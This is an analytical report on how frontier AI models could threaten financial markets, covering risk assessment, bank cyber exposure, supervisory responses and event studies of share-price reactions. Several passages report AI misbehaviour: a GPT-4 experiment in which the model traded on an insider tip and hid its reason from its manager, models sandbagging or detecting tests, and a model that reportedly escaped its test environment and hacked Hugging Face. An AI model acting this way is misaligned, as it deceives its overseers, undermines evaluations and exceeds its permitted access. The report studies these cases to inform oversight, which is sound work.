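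The scheme covers sabotage of AI research, catastrophic misuse and theft of the model. It does not include harm to markets, so the last column of this table is an inference about what developers would have to add.

| Part of the scheme | What it asks for now | Addition for markets |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Scores on general, research and cyber tests, compared with public models | Skill at finding flaws in financial software, forecasting prices and trading |
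| Motive | Tests that tempt the model to misbehave; staff vetting and security violations | A test with a profitable but forbidden trade; staff holdings in affected companies |
| Opportunity | Permissions and monitoring; numbers of people with access to the model | Access to trading accounts and payment systems; numbers of people who know the test results |
| Scope | Models riskier than the developer's public ones | Also any model whose abilities would change prices if investors knew of them |
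| Timing | 14 days after a major change, otherwise every three months | Before wide internal use and before any announcement |

In an experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, GPT-4 managed a simulated stock portfolio. The model received an insider tip, traded on it although its instructions discouraged this, and often hid the reason from its manager. Delaney and colleagues cite the experiment as an example of a test that tempts a model. A developer could run a newer version with little extra work.

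The opportunity row needs the biggest change. The scheme expressly excludes harm that insiders cause without using the model, and insider trading is harm of this kind. An employee who has read the test results but has no access to the model can still trade on those results, so a count of the people with access would miss this employee.

### Six steps for assessing market risk

The order of the steps below and their application to finance are inferences, but several steps are based on what developers already do for other dangers.

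1. List the capabilities that matter to markets. The method comes from Google DeepMind, which starts from the main ways a model could cause severe harm and works back to the smallest set of abilities it would need. The list itself is inferred: finding flaws in financial software, weakening cryptography, forecasting prices or company results, persuading large numbers of investors, and doing the work of a listed company's main product.

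2. Test for them at set points. Google checks versions of a model after each round of post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable product, and sets alert thresholds slightly below the level that would worry it. The alert gives warning in case a model crosses the real threshold between tests. A market assessment could use the same points and add two more, before wide internal use and before each limited release. OpenAI showed why early testing matters when it concluded on August 7, 2026, well before release, that Astra might have critical cyber ability.

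3. List who and what is exposed. This step is inferred. For each capability, the list should name the software, institutions and assets at risk, how many firms depend on them, and how long a repair would take. Developers rarely know which banks run which programs, so they would need help from suppliers or supervisors. Central banks have begun to look at the question. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, asked in a 2026 bulletin whether Mythos calls for a fundamental rethink of the resilience of payment, clearing and settlement systems.

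4. Trace the channel. The assessor writes out each event between the capability and the harm, and what would have to be true for it to happen. Developers do this for weapons and cyberattacks under the name of threat modeling, but its use for repricing or insider trading is inferred. A capability may need several chains. A flaw in payment software could lead to an attack, to a fall in the supplier's shares when the news gets out, and to an employee selling those shares beforehand.

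5. Estimate severity and speed. OpenAI's dollar figure is a precedent for measuring severity in money, and Google already considers how widely it will deploy a model and what rival models can do. Speed is an inferred addition. The assessor should compare the time the harm needs with the time a response needs, since a loss that builds up over months leaves room for repair and a loss within hours does not. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

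6. Decide on limits, delay or notification. There are precedents for each, though none had to do with markets. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two limits. Only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers received Mythos 5, while a weaker model answers the public's riskier questions. As for delay, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and put its largest planned run on hold. Google aims to tell governments when a model reaches a critical threshold and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. The inferred part is to write down in advance which estimates lead to which decision, so that the people who want to launch the model can't set the bar afterward.

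### An example with numbers

Suppose a developer finds during testing that an unreleased model can break into a payment program that 400 banks use. The figures that follow are illustrative and don't describe a real product.

Each month there is a chance *h* that an attacker learns of the flaw, through a leak, a theft or another model, and uses it. The supplier and the banks need *T* months to install a repair. If *h* stays the same from month to month, the chance *p* of an attack before the repair is

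*p* = 1 − (1 − *h*)ᵀ

An attack stops payments at some of the 400 banks for a number of days, and each day costs each affected bank and its customers $5 million. The expected loss is *p* times the loss from an attack. The example assumes that the banks are the same size, that the attacker steals nothing, and that banks without the program lose nothing.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
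| Monthly chance of attack, *h* | 1% | 5% | 15% |
| Months to repair, *T* | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Chance of attack before repair, *p* | 2% | 19% | 62% |
| Banks affected | 20 | 100 | 240 |
| Days without payments | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Time from break-in to stopped payments | 2 weeks | 2 days | 2 hours |
| Loss if the attack happens | $100 million | $1.5 billion | $12 billion |
| Expected loss | $2 million | $280 million | $7.5 billion |

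The expected loss in the high scenario is more than 3,700 times that in the low one. The chance of attack accounts for a factor of 31, the number of banks for 12 and the duration for 10. A test of the model's hacking skill shows that the flaw exists and that the model can exploit it, but doesn't directly measure any of these factors. The size of the loss depends on the developer's security, the supplier's speed and the banks' backup arrangements. Talking to the supplier would therefore narrow the range more than better tests of the model would.

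The estimate is still useful for comparing decisions. In the middle scenario, telling the supplier early might cut the repair time from four months to two. This would roughly halve the chance of attack, to about 10%, and the expected loss, to about $146 million. If the developer instead releases the model before the repair, and this raises *h* from 5% to 15% a month, the chance of attack becomes 48% and the expected loss about $717 million. Waiting until the banks have installed the repair would then avoid about $440 million of expected loss, which the developer can compare with the cost of the delay.

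That comparison assumes that no rival catches up. BIS notes that other models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, matched Mythos's main cyber abilities soon after Mythos was announced. If a rival releases a comparable model after two months, *h* rises to 15% for the last two months whatever the first developer does, so delaying avoids only about $195 million.

Anthropic has used a similar argument to weaken its own commitments. It originally promised to pause development if safeguards were not ready, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. Its current policy drops the unconditional promise on the grounds that pausing alone could leave the field to less careful companies. In this example, the argument reduces the value of waiting by more than half but does not eliminate it, and it is no reason to delay telling the supplier.

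The time a bank has to respond matters as well as the money at stake. The bank has two weeks to notice the intruder and disconnect the program in the low scenario, but only two hours in the high scenario. Only measures taken beforehand would help in the high scenario, so the developer should restrict internal access to the model and alert the supplier and the authorities at once.

Even the high scenario's $12 billion falls far short of the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Ten days without payments at 240 banks would probably also hurt firms that do not use the program, but tripling the daily cost would bring the total to only $36 billion. A market assessment therefore needs its own, lower threshold. It also needs a separate estimate for repricing, because the method above would have put the loss from the encryption findings of December 2026 at zero, since nobody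 used them in an attack. An assessor should not add the two estimates, because a fall in the banks' shares would partly reflect the same expected costs.

### How assessments go wrong

Testers may fail to bring out everything a model can do because they give it too little time, poor instructions or the wrong tools. Google DeepMind concedes that others may put "significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities" than it puts into its own assessment. The problem is likely to be worse in finance, where much of the important software is proprietary and a criminal with a contact inside a bank might have a copy that the developer lacks for testing. One warning sign is a score that keeps rising as testers add computing time, which means they have not found the model's limit. Another is an outsider getting a result after release that the developer's tests had ruled out. To reduce the risk of underestimating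 models, Google gives them extra tools and computing power during tests and sets its alerts to trigger early. This helps, but the size of the safety margin remains a matter of judgment.

A model may also behave differently because it suspects a test. In a simulated brokerage with made-up company names, it might refuse a forbidden trade that it would place in a real account. It might also underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Anthropic lists both among the limitations of its August report, acknowledging that models may be aware of testing more often than it believes and may have stronger hidden abilities. Signs of either problem include written reasoning that mentions a test, and behavior that changes when testers make the setting more realistic. According to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic checked for sandbagging in the 24-hour review it ran before deploying Mythos Preview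 internally. But Anthropic's policy says that the company can't make guarantees about a technology that may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". It would therefore be prudent to treat a clean result in an artificial trading test as weak evidence and to rely more on denying the model access to real accounts.

Accurate results can be out of date by the time anyone reads them. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and the evidence in it may be up to 30 days old on publication. The evidence in the latest report could therefore be seven months old just before the next one appears. Mowshowitz notes that the August report's coverage ended on July 15, about a month before publication. Anthropic addresses this delay with a separate analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research.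 OpenAI was quicker with Astra, taking 11 days from its conclusion to a public statement.

Markets can move a long way within either interval. Bitcoin's fall of almost a third in December took five days, so even the 14-day deadline that Delaney and colleagues propose would have been too slow. An assessment can also go out of date without any change to the model, for example if a bank switches to the vulnerable software. Anthropic has warned investors that its models might develop faster than it can put adequate safety measures in place, according to SecurityWeek's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026).

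Developers judge their own work, which is the hardest problem to fix. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether an assessment is adequate, although the board and a separate trust see the report and employees can raise concerns. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds that Google also relies on internal judgment, with limited external accountability. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel whether a model has crossed a threshold, though he thinks most of the decisions are good.

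His main exception was Anthropic's conclusion in November 2026 that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for automated research. The evaluator METR had just estimated that AI was making research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast. In an amended securities filing dated November 10, the day after the model's launch, Anthropic said it had met the threshold after all, based on what it expected from future models. Within days, Anthropic had drawn opposite conclusions from much the same evidence on a question that matters to its investors.

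Developers have also gotten basic facts wrong when assessing their own models. Constantin's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months without those filters. Anthropic then downgraded the verdict it had published in February. The company found and disclosed the lapse itself, which counts in its favor, but readers of the February report had relied on a safeguard that was partly missing. Axios reports that in August 2026 Anthropic also raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic admitted that its processes had errors and fell short of the rigor that more capable models would require.

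Outside review, which developers point to as the remedy, has been limited so far. Anthropic promises a full external review if a report covers a model above the automated-research threshold and leaves out information that an outside researcher would consider important. In other cases, it has to arrange a review only if the trust asks for one, and that review may stay private. Anthropic calls the practice an experiment because no well-established organizations or procedures exist for it.

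Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) carried out one such review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. Anthropic has since announced more access for independent evaluators, and METR expects different terms in future.

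Anthropic bars its external reviewers from having a financial interest in the company. For a market assessment, the rule would also have to cover shares in other companies, because a reviewer with no stake in Anthropic could still own shares in a payment supplier whose software the model had just broken.

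## Judging the threat to banks, payments and exchanges

Criminals often hack banks without disrupting the wider financial system. An attack threatens financial stability only if it disables many firms at once or lasts long enough for people to doubt that their money is safe. An assessor who finds that an unreleased model is good at hacking therefore has to judge whether it makes such an attack more likely, which depends as much on how financial firms are connected as on the model.

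### From a software flaw to forced sales

The threat would start with a flaw in software or services that many firms share, such as an operating system, a cloud service or a payment program. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found in general-purpose software. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. Developers have since fixed all of these flaws, but banks run on similar software. Many banks also depend on fragmented and sometimes decades-old IT systems, as S&P Global points out, and old systems are harder to repair.

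Sharing software makes simultaneous failure much more likely. Suppose that each of ten banks has a 2% chance of a serious outage in a given year. If the outages are independent, the chance that all ten banks have one in the same year is

0.02¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹⁷

or about one in 100 million billion. If every outage comes from one shared supplier, the chance that all ten fail together is 2%. Each bank's own risk is the same in both cases, so a bank that looks only at itself would not notice the difference. The European Central Bank (ECB) has raised this problem with the banks it supervises. An attacker who finds a flaw in one widely used product could enter many banks through their common supplier, according to The Next Web's *ECB tells eurozone banks to tighten cyber-security*.

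If an attack stops a payment system, banks don't receive money they are counting on. A bank that expects $2 billion at noon may need it for its own payments at one o'clock, so the delay spreads to the banks waiting for those payments. An attack on a clearing house can cause similar trouble in markets. A clearing house stands between the buyer and seller of a contract and collects collateral from both as prices move. If it can't calculate or collect those sums, traders can't be sure that the other side will pay, and some will stop trading.

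Most outages end before customers panic, but an attack that destroys records is more dangerous because nobody can then be certain who owns what. Britain's National Risk Register, the government's list of possible emergencies, includes a worst case in which attackers overwrite the data on hard drives in financial infrastructure. Restoring the systems could take years, and many people might withdraw their money because they no longer trusted their account balances, as The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* recounts.

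Withdrawals can then hurt banks that the attacker never touched. A hypothetical bank has $100 billion of deposits and $10 billion of its own capital. It holds $10 billion in cash, $30 billion in bonds and $70 billion in loans that it can't sell quickly. If customers withdraw $20 billion, the bank pays out all its cash and has to sell bonds to raise the other $10 billion. If other banks are selling the same bonds and the price falls by 10%, the bank loses $3 billion on the bonds it sells and those it keeps, which is 30% of its capital. A bank with the same bonds but no withdrawals would also lose $3 billion on paper.

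Central banks can usually stop this last stage by lending against the bonds, so that nobody has to sell them. Deposit insurance also gives small savers less reason to withdraw. But a central bank needs working payment systems to lend through and records to tell whether the borrower is solvent. A cyberattack could damage both, which is one reason supervisors should not assume that the tools for an ordinary bank run would work.

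The evidence is much stronger for the first step than for the later ones:

| Step | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A model finds serious flaws in software that banks use | Strong: Anthropic's examples and the banks' own tests |
| An attacker, or the model itself, uses one to disrupt a financial firm | No public case involving an unreleased model; models in testing have broken into other companies |
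| Many firms stop at once | Official scenarios only |
| Customers withdraw money and banks sell assets | Official scenarios only, although runs have often happened for other reasons |

### Why the risk starts before release

A developer that withholds a model still has to protect its weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Weights are stored in ordinary computer files, and a thief with a copy and enough computing power could run the model unmonitored and train it to stop refusing harmful requests. Unauthorized use of the developer's own service is less serious, because the developer can detect it and cut it off. In April, News Arena India reported that Anthropic had acknowledged unauthorized access to Mythos. This isn't evidence that anyone took the weights, but it suggests that unapproved people can gain access to a model within weeks of a limited release.

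A model can also reach outside systems during a test. In July OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI systems had hacked Hugging Face on its own (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). The system had escaped its testing environment, according to *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system* (Stanciuc, 2026). On September 10 Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, and Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they need to assess its models. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

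Models also acted against outsiders' systems without authorization during cybersecurity tests at Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, according to The Record. The incidents involved four organizations, one of them a government institute, so they are hard to blame on a single careless company. They show that testing is itself risky, including for any financial supervisor that tries out a model. But they don't show that a model would get into a bank by accident, because large banks probably have better defenses than the companies involved.

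Withholding a model also doesn't stop rivals from building a similar one. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, Anthropic predicted that many other developers would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. At least one rival was faster. The UK's AI Security Institute found in tests that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed at a similar level to Mythos Preview on cyber tasks. The ECB's deadline for euro-area banks to demonstrate that they were ready is the end of 2026, at the very start of the period Anthropic predicted.

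### Mythos Preview and the banks

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The company first wanted better safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave access to 11 outside partners, mostly technology companies, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank among the named partners. Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in usage credits for the model.

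On the same day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of large banks at the Treasury. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about Mythos and were taking precautions, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Officials also encouraged the banks to use Mythos to search their own systems. Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley were soon testing the model too, as Insurance Journal's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported on April 13.

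Authorities elsewhere followed within three weeks. The Bank of Canada discussed Mythos with the finance department and the major Canadian banks on April 10, a spokesperson confirmed in *Minister meeting with Anthropic over Mythos AI* (Karadeglija, 2026). By April 15, ECB supervisors were gathering information to question banks about their preparations, according to *ECB to Quiz Bankers About Risks of Anthropic’s New AI Model* (Insurance Journal, 2026). A group convened by the Bank of England met on April 22. *Mythos impact* (Surabhi, 2026) reported that India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, met bank chiefs and central bank officials on April 23.

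Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, met the central bank governor, the three largest banks and the Tokyo Stock Exchange on April 24. She told them the threat was "already upon us", according to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026). Japan then formed a working group of 36 organizations, including the Japanese units of Anthropic and OpenAI, and scheduled its first meeting for May 14, as Okasaka (2026) reported.

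The fullest public account of what the banks found is Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (May 12, 2026), which is based largely on anonymous sources. It reports that Mythos was finding from several hundred to thousands of weaknesses that the banks ranked as low to moderate, and that it was very good at combining such weaknesses into a serious one. This undermines the common practice of fixing the worst flaws within days and leaving minor ones for weeks. If an attacker can combine five minor flaws to break in, the bank has to fix at least one of them quickly, but it may not know which flaws can be combined.

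Anthropic's better-known and more alarming figure is that Glasswing's partners had found over 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by June 2, but those partners come from several industries, not only banking. Neither figure measures how many of the flaws an attacker could have used against a working bank, where firewalls, monitoring and staff checks could also block an attack.

The repairs themselves burdened banks, which were fixing in days some flaws that they might previously have left for weeks. Reuters' sources expected that banks might have to take systems offline more often. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said in May that the bank had perhaps hundreds of people working on the repairs full time. The Next Web's *US regulators pause bank cyber exams* reported that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another US bank regulator, had paused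 some cyber examinations of the largest banks to free up staff. The pause made sense if the same experts would otherwise have been answering examiners' questions, but it also reduced outside checking while banks were changing their systems unusually fast.

In June the Financial Stability Board (2026), an international body that monitors the financial system, warned that rushed or poorly executed patching could add to the problems. A model can cause an outage at a bank without any attack if the bank installs a faulty patch under pressure. An assessment that counts only attacks would leave out such outages.

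### The Financial Stability Board's letter

Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. In a letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors, he wrote that the most immediate concern about the most advanced AI models was their potential impact on cyber risk. The letter was dated August 28 (Muncaster, 2026, *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*), and the FSB published it on August 31.

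Bailey asked financial firms and their technology suppliers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". He also asked them to be able to restore critical systems from "bare metal", which means rebuilding them on empty machines after an attacker has wiped the old ones, as in Britain's worst case. A firm that keeps clean backups out of an attacker's reach and practices rebuilding from them might be back in days, which could stop an outage from turning into a loss of confidence. The advice is useful even if the danger from AI is smaller than Bailey fears, because attackers who don't use AI also wipe systems.

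Bailey's argument is mainly economic. The letter describes AI that may be able "materially to alter the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk", and treats a handful of large suppliers as the weak point. If an attack that once took a skilled team months takes a model a day, criminals can try many more targets. Stanciuc reports that the letter cites the Hugging Face breach. That breach is good evidence that a model can break into a company unaided, but it provides little evidence about whether several banks would fail together. The warning about simultaneous disruption is based on the judgment that suppliers are concentrated, not on a past case.

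Stanciuc also cites a May warning from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that AI was already fueling cyberattacks on financial institutions, and treats it as independent confirmation. But the IMF is not very independent of the FSB, since it is an FSB member and both bodies were responding to the same few developments. According to The Next Web, Anthropic was also briefing the FSB on what Mythos had found, so some of the evidence came from the company that had raised the alarm.

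The FSB's announcement of the letter (Financial Stability Board, 2026) also lists the danger that borrowing in stock markets could worsen a fall in highly valued AI-related investments. A serious cyberattack might set off such a fall, and investors who needed to sell might find that a payment system or an exchange was down. Supervisors who run separate exercises for a cyberattack and a market crash would not learn how their firms cope with both at once.

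Bailey also called on governments to support the safe release and deployment of models as a priority, because many countries have no such safeguards. Financial supervisors can require banks to practice recovery, but they generally have no power over when developers release models or how well developers guard the weights.

### The case that the warnings are overstated

CP24's *Anthropic Mythos access to grow four-fold to about 200 Glasswing partners* (2026) reported in June that some industry experts consider the fears of unfettered hacking overstated. Events up to that autumn lent some support to this view. Companies such as Microsoft issued more fixes than before, but The Record noted at the start of September that attackers had not widely exploited the newly disclosed flaws. When the ECB tightened its demands on banks, no one had publicly documented an attack that used Mythos against a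 European institution.

Firms were also fairly confident. The group that the Bank of England convened on April 22 concluded that British finance was "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). Anthropic had a commercial interest in the attention, because it sold access to Mythos and a product, Claude Security, that scans for security flaws. But it also gave away a good deal of usage and kept its most marketable model from most customers. Later in the year, the rumor that AI had broken RSA-2048 encryption showed that public alarm can go far beyond the known facts.

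But the months without a major attack are weaker evidence than they look. Few people could use Mythos, and most of them were defenders, so the quiet might mean that limited release worked. It might also mean that intruders were inside systems undetected. The British group's members were partly judging themselves when they gave their verdict. About three weeks after it, on May 15, the finance ministry, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority told firms to take further steps. They wrote that the cyber capabilities of current models were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026).

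The skeptics and the authorities often answer different questions. It is well established that these models find flaws faster than people can repair them. Nobody has attached a credible probability to a collapse of the payment system, and a headline that forecasts one overstates the case. A better test will come once criminals can use equally capable models without safeguards. If a year then passes with no rise in serious incidents at banks, the skeptics will have been largely right.

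### Who should get access first

The case for limited release is that it gives defenders time. When a supplier in the program fixes a flaw, all of its customers can install the fix, including banks that never see the model. Anthropic's choice of partners reflected this, as many of the roughly 150 organizations it added in June maintain software that others rely on. It estimated that, for most of its partners, a single major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

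Banks outside the program get less help with software they wrote themselves, since no supplier will fix it. Suppliers' patches can even leave these banks more exposed, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw, then use it against any firm that has not yet installed the patch. Euro-area banks had no access to Mythos in May, and Frank Elderson, vice chair of the ECB's supervisory arm, said this made it "even more critical that banks step up and act now", according to Insurance Journal (2026).

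Price is another barrier, although probably not the largest. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) that it read and $125 per million that it wrote. At ten tokens a line, reading 50 million lines of a bank's code once would cost $12,500. A thorough search might take a hundred passes, or $1.25 million plus the cost of the model's written analysis, which would be a large expense for a small bank. By November, its successor, Mythos 5.2, cost about two-thirds less per token, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The cost of hiring experts to check and repair the flaws a model finds has not fallen in the same way. Anthropic now considers verifying, disclosing and patching flaws the bottleneck, so a small bank might gain more from a list of tested repairs than from access to the model.

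Reuters reports that large banks have voluntarily shared some of their findings with smaller ones. In a June 8 letter published by House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2026), Representative Maxine Waters asked six large US banks how they were sharing the weaknesses and solutions with other institutions. She also complained that the banks had not briefed the committee. How they share this information matters because banks in the program, besides becoming safer, learn about flaws in suppliers' products before competitors and investors do, and can market themselves as better protected.

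Access can also depend on politics. Michael Theurer, a board member at Germany's central bank, warned that firms without the technology could come to depend on state assistance, according to it-daily's *Banks worried*. The US government later used export controls to make Anthropic suspend all access to Mythos 5, then let the company restore it for some US organizations. A foreign bank that had built its defenses around the model would have lost them through no fault of its own.

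On balance, limited release seems better than immediate public release for a model with these skills, provided that the benefits reach firms outside the program. No authority has set the order in which financial firms should get access. The chain of events above suggests starting with shared suppliers and the operators of payment and clearing systems, because a repair there protects the most firms. The largest banks would come next, if they agree to share their findings with smaller banks through a common channel. Developers could also give supervisors outside the United States a summary of the flaws that affect their banks, even if those banks can't use the model. The arrangement should end on a set date, or sooner if a rival developer catches up, because the firms left out would then face attackers who may have a similar model.

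## Estimating how prices react to news of a capability

Until news of a capability is out, a developer has to estimate how share prices will react to it from earlier episodes. The usual method is the event study, which financial economists use to separate a share's reaction to one piece of news from the movement of the whole market.

### How the news reaches other companies' shares

Most of the falls in 2026 came from fear of competition. For example, investors worried that models would do the work of legal research or security software for a fraction of the price.

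News of a model can also change expected demand for chips and data centers. In the best-known example, shares in the AI chipmaker Nvidia fell 17.0% in January 2025 after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) links the fall to DeepSeek's claim that it had trained the model unusually cheaply, which implied that developers would need fewer chips than analysts had assumed. In July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3 at close to the usual price of a leading model. Nvidia's shares fell 4.6%, while those of Zhipu AI, a rival Chinese developer, fell 35.1%. Investors seem to have read the first release as news about chip demand and the second as news about competition between developers.

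Investors may also doubt whether a developer can sell its model at all. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI and Anthropic staff fear top AI models are too dangerous* (2026) argued that a model withheld for safety reasons earns no revenue, and that the share prices of data-center builders, chip suppliers and cloud platforms are based on the expectation that new models will keep arriving on schedule. By the same logic, shares in the companies that the model threatened should rise, because those companies have longer to prepare. But investors usually also learn from the news what the withheld model can do, which is bad for the same companies, so their shares could rise or fall overall.

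### A worked event study: IBM on February 23, 2026

A share's return is its percentage change in price over a day. An event study describes the share's normal behavior with two numbers. Beta (*β*) is its usual sensitivity to the market, so a share with a beta of 1.5 tends to fall 1.5% when the market falls 1%. Alpha (*α*) is its average return on a day when the market doesn't move. The abnormal return on day *t* is

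*ARₜ* = *Rₜ* − (*α* + *βRₘₜ*)

where *Rₜ* is the share's return and *Rₘₜ* is the market's. Researchers estimate *α* and *β* from a period before the news. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, used roughly 100 trading days, ending 20 days before the event. The researcher then adds up the abnormal returns over the event window, the days on which the news should affect the price. The sum is the cumulative abnormal return.

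The event day is the first trading day on which investors could act on the news. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026), which tests how well AI models predict reactions to company filings, assigns a filing to the same day if it arrives before the market closes and to the next trading day if it arrives later.

On Monday, February 23, 2026, Anthropic published a blog post saying that Claude Code, its programming tool, could help teams modernize systems written in COBOL "in quarters instead of years". COBOL is an old programming language that banks, insurers and governments still run on IBM mainframes. IBM's shares fell 13.18% that day to $223.35 (Gairola, 2026, *IBM Stock Is Trending After Crating 13%*), their biggest one-day drop since October 18, 2000 (Thomas, 2026, *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000*). The S&P 500 fell 1.04%, or 71.76 points, to 6,837.75 (WTOP, 2026, *How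 major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026*).

Alpha is small enough to ignore over a single day, since even a share that beat the market by 10% a year would have a daily alpha of only about 0.04%. Estimates of beta vary with the period and the index, so the table shows results for three values.

| Assumed beta | Return expected from the market's fall | IBM's abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.52% | −12.66% |
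| 1.0 | −1.04% | −12.14% |
| 1.5 | −1.56% | −11.62% |

The choice hardly matters here. With a beta of 1, the market's decline accounts for about $2.70 of the $33.91 that each share lost.

To check whether an abnormal return could be ordinary noise, researchers divide the cumulative abnormal return by *σ*√*L*, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the share's daily abnormal returns and *L* is the number of days in the window. They usually treat a result beyond about 2 in either direction as significant. For illustration, if IBM's *σ* were 1.5%, the one-day result would be −12.14 / 1.5 = −8.1. If it were 3%, the result would still be −4.0. IBM's shares had not fallen this far in more than 6,000 trading days, which also suggests, without any assumption about *σ*, that the fall was not ordinary noise.

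The blog post is the likely cause of IBM's unusual return that day, but the market was also reacting to new US tariffs, as The National's *US markets end lower amid revived tariff concerns and AI displacement fears* (2026) reported. Subtracting the market's return removes the effect of tariffs only if they hurt IBM about as much as its beta predicts. It also removes a little of the effect under study, because fear of AI helped cause the market's fall.

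Gong's study of the same episode shows how much the choice of event window affects the estimate. It covers eight companies, including IBM, that earn money from maintaining or replacing old systems, and it sets the event day at February 24. The group's average cumulative abnormal return was −6.39% from February 23 to 25, but only −0.92% over February 24 and 25. The difference implies an abnormal return of about −5.5% on February 23, the day of the blog post, so a study that began one day later would have missed most of the decline.

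The study also covers 16 banks, insurers and payment companies. They should have lost less than the vendors or even gained, because cheaper modernization would cut their costs, yet their returns averaged −2.61% over the three days. Other news, perhaps about tariffs, was probably hurting their shares. Gong measured these returns against seven large software and cloud companies, which were also exposed to AI news, so the figures could understate the effect on both groups. Gong presents the results as exploratory.

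### Product launches in February 2026

IBM's fall and the year's first big sell-off were both reactions to products that customers could already use. On Friday, January 30, Anthropic released plug-ins that let its office assistant, Claude Cowork, automate tasks in law, sales, marketing and data analysis. The following Tuesday, shares in Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, were down nearly 18% at one point (Reuters, *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks*, 2026). They lost more than 15% that day, as did shares in the legal-technology company LegalZoom (Zahn, *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week*, 2026).

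A fund of US software shares fell 4.6% on the same Tuesday, its sixth daily fall in a row, after losing 15% in January, according to The Edge Singapore. The January loss makes the effect of the news harder to estimate. It averages about 0.8% a day over 20 trading days, so a model fitted to January would count a 0.8% daily fall as normal and give a smaller abnormal return for February. But fear of AI may have caused some of the January losses too, in which case the model would understate the effect.

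Anthropic's next launch was closer to an unreleased model. Claude Code Security, a tool that scans programs for security flaws, was available only as a limited research preview, according to B2B News' *Cybersecurity stocks slump on AI fears* (2026). Anthropic announced it at 1 p.m. New York time on Friday, February 20, and cybersecurity shares began to fall within minutes, according to Benzinga's *Cybersecurity Stocks Are Cratering On AI Threat* (2026). The timing is good evidence that the announcement caused the fall, because other news is unlikely to hit the same industry in the same few minutes.

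The losses on later days are harder to attribute. CrowdStrike and Zscaler, two large security companies, each lost nearly 10% on Monday, when the tariff news and the COBOL post were also circulating. By Tuesday, CrowdStrike was down nearly 17% from its price before the announcement.

### The Mythos leak and announcement

The clearest price reaction to an unreleased model came on Friday, March 27, 2026, after Anthropic's draft post about Mythos leaked. Investors knew little about the model beyond the company's own description. Wallstreetcn's *AI "Backfiring" on Cybersecurity?* (2026) recorded the lowest prices in early trading, and ShareCompare (2026) gave prices at 11:15 a.m. in New York, less than two hours after the market opened.

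| Company | Early low | 11:15 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Tenable | −13% | −8.3% |
| Zscaler | −9.5% | −5.6% |
| Palo Alto Networks | −8.2% | −5.5% |
| CrowdStrike | −7.8% | −5.4% |

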